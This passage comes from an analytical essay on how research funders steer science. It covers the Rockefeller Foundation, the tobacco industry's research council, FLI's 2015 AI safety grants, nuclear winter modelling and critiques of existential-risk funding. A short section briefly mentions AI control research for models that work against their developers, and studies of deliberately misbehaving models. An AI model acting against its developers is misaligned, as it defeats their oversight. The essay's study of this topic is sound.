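One explanation is that scientists wrote proposals to suit the call and then carried on with much of their old work. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues describe grant proposals as strategic documents, and note that basic findings still help scientists publish and advance their careers. More innocently, each project received one label for its main purpose, even if it included several kinds of research, and laboratory scientists may simply publish more papers per project than policy researchers. Proposals and papers also differ in style, which can affect how software sorts them. The software's labels matched those of human experts for 82% of projects and 95% of papers.

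The comparison tracks programmes rather than individual researchers, so it can't show whether anyone changed subject. The EU may have got its new portfolio by funding different scientists. Similarly, a list of grant titles from an existential-risk funder is likely to overstate how much the research changed. A better test would compare what the same researchers published before and after receiving a grant.

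### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation, which supported molecular biology, is the classic example of a private funder that may have created a discipline. In 1932 the foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural science programme. Weaver wanted biologists to use the methods of physics and chemistry, and in the foundation's report for 1938 he named the new area "molecular biology".

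Much of the money went on instruments and techniques. The foundation supported work in Uppsala on the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them, and William Astbury's X-ray studies of wool and other fibres in Leeds. It also funded George Beadle's work on the genetics of bread mould at Stanford and the chemist Linus Pauling's work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

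Pauling was already established for his work on the structure of minerals and the nature of chemical bonds when the foundation let him know that it was more interested in biology. In the mid-1930s he turned to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and later to proteins in general. He could take his methods with him, so the switch was smaller than it sounds. The foundation was also in a strong position, because the US government paid for little university research before the Second World War.

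The historian Lily Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation shaped the discipline. In her account, it favoured the study of molecules, especially proteins, by large teams with expensive equipment. She tied this to a wider Rockefeller agenda, the "Science of Man", whose sponsors hoped that knowledge of biology and psychology would help control human behaviour. The scientists did not need to share that hope to do sound work on proteins, the subject the foundation had chosen to fund.

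Robert Kohler, another historian, studied how Weaver managed science, first in a 1976 article and later in *Partners in Science* (1991). He describes Weaver as an active manager who sought out promising people and negotiated projects with them. But Weaver also relied on scientists to tell him what was worth doing, so he and the scientists influenced each other.

In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am challenged the view that Weaver's policy deserved credit for molecular biology. She argued that the foundation mainly transferred instruments from physics to biology and deferred to eminent physical scientists, while it passed over more original ideas. Her example was a group around the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham, which wanted an institute combining biology with mathematics, physics and chemistry. The foundation declined to pay for it. Other historians replied in the same journal, *Social Studies of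 Science*, in 1984, and the disagreement was never fully resolved.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as molecular biology. Weaver backed the field early and heavily if its core is the use of physical instruments to study large molecules, but his emphasis on proteins looks like a detour if its core is the theory of how genes carry information. The rest of the dispute is about what would have happened without his money. Weaver looked for people who were already doing well, so their later successes are poor evidence that his grants caused them. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 in a Cambridge unit funded mainly by the Medical Research Council, a British public body. But the unit had grown out of Max Perutz's research on haemoglobin, which the Rockefeller Foundation had supported since before the Second World War. Nobody can observe whether the public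 money would have come without those earlier grants.

Abir-Am's criticism raises a different problem for existential-risk funders than the usual complaint about steering does. A funder may move a field in roughly the direction it wanted and still choose the less original ideas available. This failure would be hard to see afterwards, because the projects it turned down would have left no results.

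### The tobacco industry's research council

American tobacco companies showed that a funder can tilt a body of research without asking anyone to falsify a result. In 1954, after reports linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, the companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those responsible for protecting public health. They also set up a committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, to fund independent scientists. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board. By 1986 the council claimed more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 published papers.

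*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares tobacco funding with technology companies' funding of AI ethics, and summarizes evidence from historians and lawsuits about the tobacco industry's research council. Most of the council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals based on the premise that smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. They looked for research that might attribute lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

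Much of the resulting science was good. But if a funder pays for ten accurate studies of other possible causes of cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and none on cigarettes, smoking starts to look in the journals like one possible cause among many. To detect this, an investigator would have to see the proposals that the council rejected, because checking the ten papers for errors would not reveal it.

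The grants were also useful for public relations. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported, as evidence of the industry's sense of responsibility. What the scientists had studied hardly mattered for this purpose.

It is unclear how many scientists the council persuaded to change topics. Its choice of proposals is well documented, but some of its grantees would have studied the same harmless questions without it. If getting scientists to switch was as expensive as in Myers's data, the easiest method would have been to help labs that already studied other causes of disease to grow. The companies' effect on research results is a separate matter.

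### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Existential-risk funders also choose among proposals, and their choices can bias a body of research even if every grantee is honest and free to publish. Eminent advisers offer little protection against this, as the advisory board of the Council for Tobacco Research shows. A public list of grants offers little protection either, because it omits the rejected applications, which hold the evidence of bias.

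The comparison with other fields mostly fails when it comes to commercial interest. Tobacco companies stood to lose customers if scientists confirmed that smoking kills, whereas a donor who worries about engineered pandemics sells nothing that depends on the answer. Money from AI companies is a partial exception. Anthropic's founders have pledged shares whose value could depend on which AI dangers scientists study and what rules governments then adopt. It is unclear which way this would bias them, since alarming research might frighten off Anthropic's customers or lead them to choose it over less cautious rivals.

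Funders with nothing to sell can also do harm. The Rockefeller Foundation had no product to protect, and scientists have complained about the Gates Foundation's dominance in malaria research. The careers of a charity's staff may also depend on a danger continuing to look serious.

The council presented itself as a neutral sponsor of research on smoking and health, and its real purpose stayed hidden until litigation exposed it in 1998. Existential-risk funders state their concerns publicly, and several publish their grants, so readers who see their names on a paper can take their views into account. They are less open about the proposals they reject.

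The tobacco companies privately accepted that the early studies on smoking were right, and paid scientists to study other questions. Existential-risk donors do nearly the opposite, paying scientists to study the danger that worries them. Their most likely mistake is drawing too much attention to a danger that turns out to be small. But the evidence about their motives is weaker, because it comes mainly from their own public statements, whereas historians of tobacco have the companies' internal documents.

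Sincere funders can also bias research. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry funding distorts research through the incentives it creates, whether or not anyone intends it to. A donor who sincerely believes that AI could end humanity might reject a proposal that starts from the opposite view because it seems a poor use of money. If most of the field's donors did the same, the published research would lean towards finding danger, much as the council's research leaned away from it. One check is whether these funders have paid for studies that could have shown their fears to be exaggerated.

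## What existential-risk grants changed in research

Few funders publish an estimate of what their grantees would have done without the money. Open Philanthropy published one for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 AI safety programme, but it had helped fund the programme and so had an interest in the result.

### The 2015 AI safety programme

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and soon afterwards Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research. FLI opened a call for proposals on 22 January, with short initial proposals due by 1 March, according to Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016). *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications asking for roughly $100 million. Reviewers invited the strongest quarter to write full proposals. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk's gift covered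 up to $6 million of this, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), its grants were for research that would "otherwise go unperformed", so good candidates would generally be poor candidates for funding from a government agency or a company. The institute excluded work on making AI more capable and gave priority to projects that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then.

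Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, another FLI founder, had run a physics grant-maker, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), since 2006. FQxI's *FAQs* use nearly the same wording as FLI about research that would otherwise not be done, and set the same 15% limit on overheads. The two men seem to have taken a procedure meant for speculative physics and applied it to AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the names of its outside reviewers confidential. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals* describes the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. One known member of the review panel was Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic.

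The projects covered a wide range of subjects. Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Owain Evans at Oxford and Paul Christiano each worked on getting AI systems to learn what people want. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons. Other projects dealt with legal liability and AI's effects on the economy.

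The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the largest grant as $1.5 million for a policy research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. That was about a fifth of the money awarded, the share FLI had expected to spend on policy. Four grants for conferences and education came to about $449,000, or 6%, though FLI had expected to spend 15%. The other 32 projects shared roughly $5 million, an average of about $160,000 each.

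The grants were small for an established laboratory. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which sets out Open Philanthropy's reasons for contributing, mentions that FLI had told finalists their odds would be better if they asked for less than $100,000. Some strong groups withdrew between rounds, and GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason. It also thought this might explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of the AI progress that followed. If so, the grants were too small to keep some of the people best placed to work on the systems FLI was worried about.

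### Which projects depended on the money

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* sorts many of the 37 projects into groups and, for most groups, gives a guess about what would have happened without the programme.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No estimate |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely |
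| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| A rationality training group and its summer school | 2 | No estimate |

If the groups do not overlap, another eight projects went undescribed. Only nine of the 37, or 24%, were clearly judged to need the money. If every project without an estimate needed it too, the total rises to 23, or 62%. By Open Philanthropy's own account, then, between about a quarter and three-fifths of the programme was probably new research, and researchers already meant to do much of the rest.

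Even this range is uncertain, because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and had little confidence in its judgments. Many of those judgments came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the programme before Open Philanthropy hired him, and FLI's staff read the review before it was published. All of these people had some reason to think well of the programme, which makes the admission about the 14 projects in the middle rows more believable.

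Musk's money was coming anyway, so the effect of Open Philanthropy's own $1,186,000 has to be judged separately. In 2015 GiveWell thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded the extra projects without this contribution. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was less sure. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, but FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Six of the eight had gone fairly well by 2017.

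Open Philanthropy may have had as much influence through its adviser as through its money. In the first round of review, Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and ten went forward. Staff believed, but were not certain, that these ten would have failed without him. Four of them received grants, so one reviewer's opinion may have decided more than a tenth of the programme.

FLI had also tried to keep out researchers who merely relabelled their existing work. It called this "fishing for money" and promised not to fund such proposals or renew any it had funded by mistake. Two years later Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried that researchers were describing their existing work as AI safety.

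Project summaries don't show whether a grant changed what a researcher worked on. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, for example, proposed to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that machines such as aircraft behave safely, to systems that contain AI. Engineers had already used KeYmaera on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The grant may have changed the direction of his research, or it may have paid for improvements to KeYmaera that he would have made anyway. Someone would have to compare his papers from before and after 2015 to find out.

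A better test would compare the winners with the finalists who were turned down. There were about 75 finalists, so nearly 40 people should have had similar qualifications and an interest in the topic but no grant. If they were as likely as the winners to be publishing on AI safety five years later, the grants had little effect. The sample is small, and only FLI could run this test properly, because it does not release rejected proposals.

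### Who was already there, and who stayed

Several of the winners had been working on AI risk for years. Benja Fallenstein belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, was already comparing the computing power of brains and supercomputers to forecast when AI might match people. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. He said in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* that the money would let Oxford "expand its research in this area".

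Most of these people stayed in the field. Evans and Christiano became two of the best-known researchers in AI safety, and Grace still runs AI Impacts. The grants may have kept them in paid research when few other funders would have, but all of them had chosen the subject before FLI paid them, so their later careers are poor evidence that the grants changed anything else.

The newcomers are more informative, and their paths differ:

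- Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist known for work on game theory, used his grant to study how a machine might make moral judgments. He later published a book on the subject with two colleagues and set up a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems.
- Long Ouyang proposed software that works out what a user means from an incomplete request. In 2022 he was the lead author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that learned to follow instructions from human ratings.
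- Stefano Ermon at Stanford worked on making AI reasoning more reliable. He has since become better known for methods of generating images.

Three careers out of 37 are weak evidence either way, but Conitzer's looks like a case of successful steering. Ermon seems to resemble the scientists in Myers's data, who changed direction for a few years at most. Ouyang is harder to classify, because OpenAI might have hired him without the grant and his work there was useful both commercially and for safety.

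By early 2017 FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. These totals measure activity more than effect. FLI used more of Musk's money for a second round in 2018. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, described that round as narrower and focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (Future of Life Institute, 2018). It would have offered less to researchers on weapons or employment who had entered through the first round.

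### Nuclear winter

Outside AI, Open Philanthropy has supported research on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would rise high enough to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war. Brian Toon, now at the University of Colorado, co-wrote the 1983 paper that made the theory famous. He and Alan Robock of Rutgers University had been modelling smaller nuclear wars since about 2007.

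Open Philanthropy came late to research on the climate effects of nuclear conflict. Its staff talked to Alan Robock in July 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Professor Alan Robock, Distinguished Professor, Department of Environmental Sciences* (2016), and the proposal followed in February 2017. In March it awarded a three-year grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling* (2017) puts at $2,982,206. A second grant, of $3 million according to Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)*, extended the work for another three years. Together the grants averaged about $1 million a year.

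In *Environmental and Human Impacts of Nuclear War* (2017), Robock and Toon promised to calculate in detail for the first time what a nuclear war would do to farming, the ocean food chain and people's access to food. They and their colleagues later published such estimates. A 2020 paper led by Jonas Jägermeyr found that five million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan would cut the world's maize harvest by about 13% over five years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could starve after a larger war between the same countries, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

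All these figures depend on an assumption about how much soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged that assumption. They simulated the fires in the scenario from Robock and Toon's 2007 work, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the simulation, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier figure of five million. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain would soon wash it out, and no nuclear winter followed.

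The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere and got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about the fires. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that Reisner's group had modelled a landscape with too little fuel for a dense Asian city and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. Reisner's group stood by its conclusion. A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the city contained.

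The US National Academies reviewed the evidence at Congress's request in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee treated severe effects on climate and food as a serious possibility but found large uncertainties at each step, from what would burn to how societies would respond. It called for better data and systematic comparisons between models. The report did not settle the dispute in either group's favour. The starvation figures are therefore best read as conditional on roughly that much soot reaching that height.

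The central idea and the climate modelling would have existed without the grants, because they came first. The challenge from Los Alamos probably would have too, since it was aimed at the 2007 scenario and came from a government laboratory. The grants probably mattered more for the estimates of harvests, fisheries and starvation. Good Ventures notes that the first grant would mainly pay the salaries and tuition of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and these researchers do most of the work of linking a climate model to a crop model. Robock and Toon might have found public money for some of this work, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for a six-year programme.

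The grants appear to have expanded and advanced an existing line of research, as the professors in Myers and Tham's survey expected to do with extra money. The grants probably led few senior scientists to change topics. The young researchers they funded may well have studied some other part of the climate without the money.

### How a research community forms

Field-building aims at people like those graduate students, who have little to lose by choosing a new subject. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares concerns and a way of deciding what counts as knowledge about them.

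"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Each does something different for newcomers. For example, a mathematics student who is vaguely worried about AI might read arguments on a forum such as LessWrong, where established researchers post drafts and answer comments within days. The career service 80,000 Hours tells her that AI risk is among the most important problems she could work on. She joins a reading course, and then perhaps a paid fellowship in which a researcher at one of the funded groups supervises her first project.

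Students can learn from prizes which questions donors want answered. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views about AI risk, and a student can enter a contest like that without a doctorate or an academic post. Researchers also share a common set of forecasts, such as the odds of human-level AI by a certain year, which they cite when they explain why their work is urgent.

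Each step is small and makes the next one easier. After a few years the student may be supervising fellows or judging prizes herself. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other in this way, and that members carry its assumptions into companies, universities and government. The people who judge whether an idea is promising often joined the community by the same route as those who propose it.

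Most disciplines have summer schools, prizes and informal networks, and the Rockefeller Foundation also paid for fellowships. Ahmed and colleagues are more interested in how moral conviction becomes mixed with claims to knowledge. A physicist who doubts her supervisor's theory is only disagreeing about physics, but a student who comes to doubt that AI threatens humanity may lose her reason for joining and many of her friends.

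An ethnography can show how such a community works but not how much of it the money produced. This one had no comparison group of students who never encountered the forums or fellowships. People who write a lot online are also easier to observe than those who read one article and went back to their degrees, so the community may look more uniform than it is. Many of the students were already worried about AI before anyone offered them a course. Funders could run the same near-miss comparison here, since popular fellowships reject most applicants, or they could assign places by lottery.

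### From private grants to public programmes

Private money can have a larger effect if it changes what governments fund. The 2015 programme may have done this on a small scale. According to Open Philanthropy's 2017 review, an official at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of non-medical basic research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the grants had contributed. It thought a military research programme on explaining AI decisions might also be connected, but had no specific evidence.

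In 2023, NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. NSF asked for research on making AI systems safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. It excluded proposals that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. This restriction closely resembled FLI's in 2015. The first awards totalled about $11 million.

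How much the donor changed depends on what NSF would have done alone. Suppose a donor pays $5 million of a $20 million programme. If NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on ordinary AI research, the donor has steered all $20 million. If NSF had already planned a $15 million safety programme, the donor has steered only its own $5 million. NSF has run programmes on the safety of software and robots for many years, so the first case is less likely. But NSF's exclusion of general performance work was unusual and closely fits the donor's view of the field.

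Public agencies also gain from such an arrangement. NSF's reviewers judge the proposals, so the donor gives up most of its control over individual grants. Researchers who would never apply to an effective altruist charity may apply to NSF.

Critics have worried more about the staff these grants pay for. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was started with Open Philanthropy's money, was paying the salaries of AI and biosecurity fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the offices were drafting AI legislation. His sources feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote catastrophes and rules that suit the leading AI companies.

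Horizon says that it does not tell fellows what to think, and that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Offices that wanted AI expertise also had few other ways to get it. One was a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but Politico reported that December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were paying for some of its AI fellows. Without Horizon, an office might have had nobody who understood AI, or somebody paid by the industry. This suggests that the alternative to a Horizon fellow was not always a neutral adviser, though it does not show that the fellows had no influence.

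The RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the US government, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. RAND confirmed that its researchers had contributed and said such advice was part of its normal work.

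It is hard to tell how much the grants influenced President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had long been concerned about catastrophic risks and had recently worked in the White House, so officials might have consulted him regardless of who funded RAND's research. The grants did let RAND hire more people to work out the details. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that policy influence is a much less secure gain than a generation of trained researchers.

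In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute. They had heard that NIST planned to fund outside research groups, reportedly including RAND, without an open competition. They also complained that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts. NIST told reporters that it was considering a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

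The complaint matters because public agencies may adopt a private funder's weaknesses along with its priorities. A small study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), gives the complaint some support. It examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations.

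The sample had only ten papers, so the true share that cite independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. He also had no matching sample from the rest of AI research, where independent replication may be nearly as rare. Companies and universities publish alignment papers too, not just donors' grantees, so the result is better evidence about the field than about its funding.

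### AI progress and company hiring

AI safety might have grown without any grants. AI systems improved greatly after 2015, companies began to sell them to the public, and chatbots that insulted customers or ignored instructions became a commercial problem. Companies would have hired safety researchers to fix this, and students would have entered the field for those jobs.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model. Human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful, so a company would want the research on it even if it didn't care about existential risk. The count probably understates the companies' safety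 research because it leaves out unpublished work.

But the companies had ties to the community that donors had paid for. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three. The companies and the community also shared people. In 2016 six researchers, several of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which persuaded many machine-learning researchers that the subject was respectable. Its first author, Amodei, had reviewed proposals for FLI. Two of the others, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had money from the 2015 programme, and the paper credits an FLI grant for Christiano's part.

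Even so, the grants don't deserve credit for everything these people did. Christiano was already working on the problem, and *Superintelligence* had made an impression on Musk before he gave FLI any money. Books and friendships spread concern about AI to some of the companies' founders and some of the donors, and that concern may have led to both the grants and the hiring.

One way to separate the effect of grants from that of AI progress and company money is to compare topics. Suppose that papers on a topic that both companies and donors support rise from 10 a year to 60, while papers on a similar topic that only companies support rise from 10 to 40. If the topics are otherwise alike, the grants account for 20 of the 50 additional papers, and AI progress and company money account for the other 30. But donors look for topics that companies neglect. Those topics might have grown more slowly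 than others without grants, so this comparison would tend to understate the grants' effect.

The neglected topics are therefore the most informative. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers about risks from interactions between AI systems, two about systems safe by design, and one in which researchers deliberately built a misbehaving model to study it. They expected companies to have little reason to do more in these three areas. They also found no company papers on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developers.

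Control is probably the best evidence that the donors changed research. In December 2023, Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, published the paper that set out the approach. The three companies had by then published nothing that Delaney and colleagues would count as control research. Google DeepMind included similar safeguards in its 2025 safety plan. Companies might have reached the idea on their own once their models were doing more work unsupervised, so the grants may have brought it forward by only a few years. The study of misbehaving models is weaker evidence, because Anthropic took it up sooner than Delaney and colleagues had expected, partly in joint work with Redwood.

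Company hiring and AI progress can probably explain most of the field's growth since 2022, and nearly all of the growth in work that also improves products. They do much less to explain why anyone studied these problems in 2015, when there was little to sell, or why some researchers later worked on topics that no company was publishing on.

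## Whether existential-risk research crowds out work on present harms

A grant that draws a student into AI safety may keep her from studying something else. Critics who work on the harms AI does now, such as biased hiring software and faked videos, believe the growth of AI safety has reduced work on their own subject.

Gebru made this complaint in a 2022 article for *Wired*, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She argued that rich donors from the movement were fuelling a research agenda built around an imagined all-powerful machine, in the name of saving humanity. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer attack on the donors' beliefs. TESCREAL, the acronym in its title, stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Gebru and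 Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement to build it uses the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed.

Much of the money the critics object to belongs to companies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, opens by describing big technology companies "throwing money" at artificial general intelligence. If a foundation cancelled all its AI grants, those companies' budgets would not change.

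A 2023 editorial in *Nature* focused more on public debate, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in Huw Price's 2024 essay *Big bang, low bar*).

AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning group based in Berlin, has set out the objection in most detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) begin with the arithmetic that longtermists use, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly unlimited number of future people, outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. Even a certain violation of someone's rights will therefore always count for less. Loi and colleagues accept that research on present and distant risks could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other".

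That would be true of a donor who applied the arithmetic to all their giving. Tuna and Moskovitz, the largest existential-risk funders, do not, since most of their giving has gone to other causes. Within their AI budget, staff could still let extinction risk override present harms when choosing between projects on extinction and projects on, say, discrimination.

The critics combine three claims that need different evidence:

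| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| AI safety takes money from work on present harms | Funders would have paid for more of that work if they had not supported AI safety |
| Talk of extinction takes attention from present harms | The public, journalists or legislators do less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| The word "safety" has narrowed | People who study present harms lose grants, posts or influence because "safety" no longer covers their work |

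### Where the money would have gone

Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety, citing a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. They give no comparable figure for work on present harms. Even a very large gap between the two would not show that one field had taken money from the other.

Existential-risk funding diverts money from research on present harms only if somebody, such as the donor, would otherwise have spent it on that research. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to AI safety. If she was choosing among causes of every kind and her second choice was malaria, research on present AI harms has lost nothing. If she had already decided to spend the money on AI and would otherwise have put 30% of it into studying bias, research on present harms has lost $30 million.

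Coefficient Giving looks more like the first donor, because its staff compare causes of every kind. If it had not funded AI safety, much of the money would probably have gone to a different cause. But losing even a small fraction of that money can matter to a small field. If 2% of the $1 billion it expected to commit to AI safety in 2026 would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, that work would lose $20 million in a year.

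Some existential-risk money also goes to research on present harms, including a grant to Wang's Cornell lab through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track. The grant is small compared with the fund's other AI grants, but it is hard to describe it as diverting money from work on present harms.

The donor's example could also lead other funders to change their plans. Several foundations outside effective altruism pay for research on AI in everyday use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) thank three of them: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. If a foundation like these moved its grants to AI safety because the subject had become fashionable, the first donor would have diverted another funder's money. But alarming headlines about extinction could also prompt a foundation that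 had never considered AI to start a programme on discrimination by AI systems.

Putting the possibilities together gives:

net loss to present-harm research = a + b − c

The net effect on funding for research on present harms depends on how much the safety donor would otherwise have given to it, how much other funders moved out of it, and how much new money it gained because AI as a whole attracted more interest. If the donor would have given $2 million and other funders moved out $5 million, the field loses $3 million if it gains $4 million in new money, but comes out $3 million ahead if it gains $10 million. Neither the critics nor the donors have estimated any of these amounts.

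Public agencies are a good place to start looking for evidence of crowding out. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon from 2019 and made its last round of awards in 2022. A year later it announced the safety programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. Open Philanthropy's offer displaced the fairness programme if NSF would otherwise have renewed it, but the timing is a coincidence if the partnership with Amazon was always going to end after three rounds. NSF's internal planning papers might show which explanation is right.

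### What researchers say about funding

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what stops them from doing research with human subjects. Such research can measure what a chatbot or a hiring tool does to the people who use it. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (highly impactful), respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8.

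Interviews with 17 researchers suggest why money is short. One lost a major grant and could not run a neuroscience experiment on how people work with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Another said computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper, so a funder could support 300 computational papers for the price of that experiment. The experiment was probably more expensive than most human studies, but the difference in cost could lead even a funder with no interest in extinction to favor computational work.

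The survey also allows a rough test of the charge that donors funded safety at the expense of people who study AI's effects on society. If they had, those people should report a greater shortage of money than technical researchers do. They rated lack of funding at 2.2, and technical researchers rated it at 2.1. The comparison covers only 58 people, who were answering about human studies rather than their work in general, so it could miss a real difference. The survey also could not reach anyone who had already left the field for lack of money.

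Some interviewees saw an imbalance. One governance researcher said "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference where Bo and colleagues found many of their participants. Another interviewee, who reviews grant applications, saw funders beginning to include more social research. Other obstacles had little to do with donors. One doctoral student said their adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores, so the student planned to slip social questions they cared about into what would look like an ordinary AI thesis.

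### Two communities that seldom write together

Critics also worry about talent, which a funder cannot replace as quickly as money. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) use the term "Distraction Argument" for the complaint that existential risk draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups. They measured how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are, but did not try to decide whether the argument is right.

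One study searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, then used a language model to check each match. This left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. At these conferences, at least, ethics has not become a small field compared with safety.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, but the share was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Because the overall figure is higher than both, it seems that they either treated mixed authors as a separate group or left out many of those authors' links. Mixed authors made up 51% of the people in this network, so this choice matters a good deal to the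 overall figure.

Roytburg and Miller also report a measure that is easier to interpret: the share of ethics authors who can be reached from a safety author within five co-authorship links. This share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network. The two communities are further apart than chance would make them, but they are not cut off from each other.

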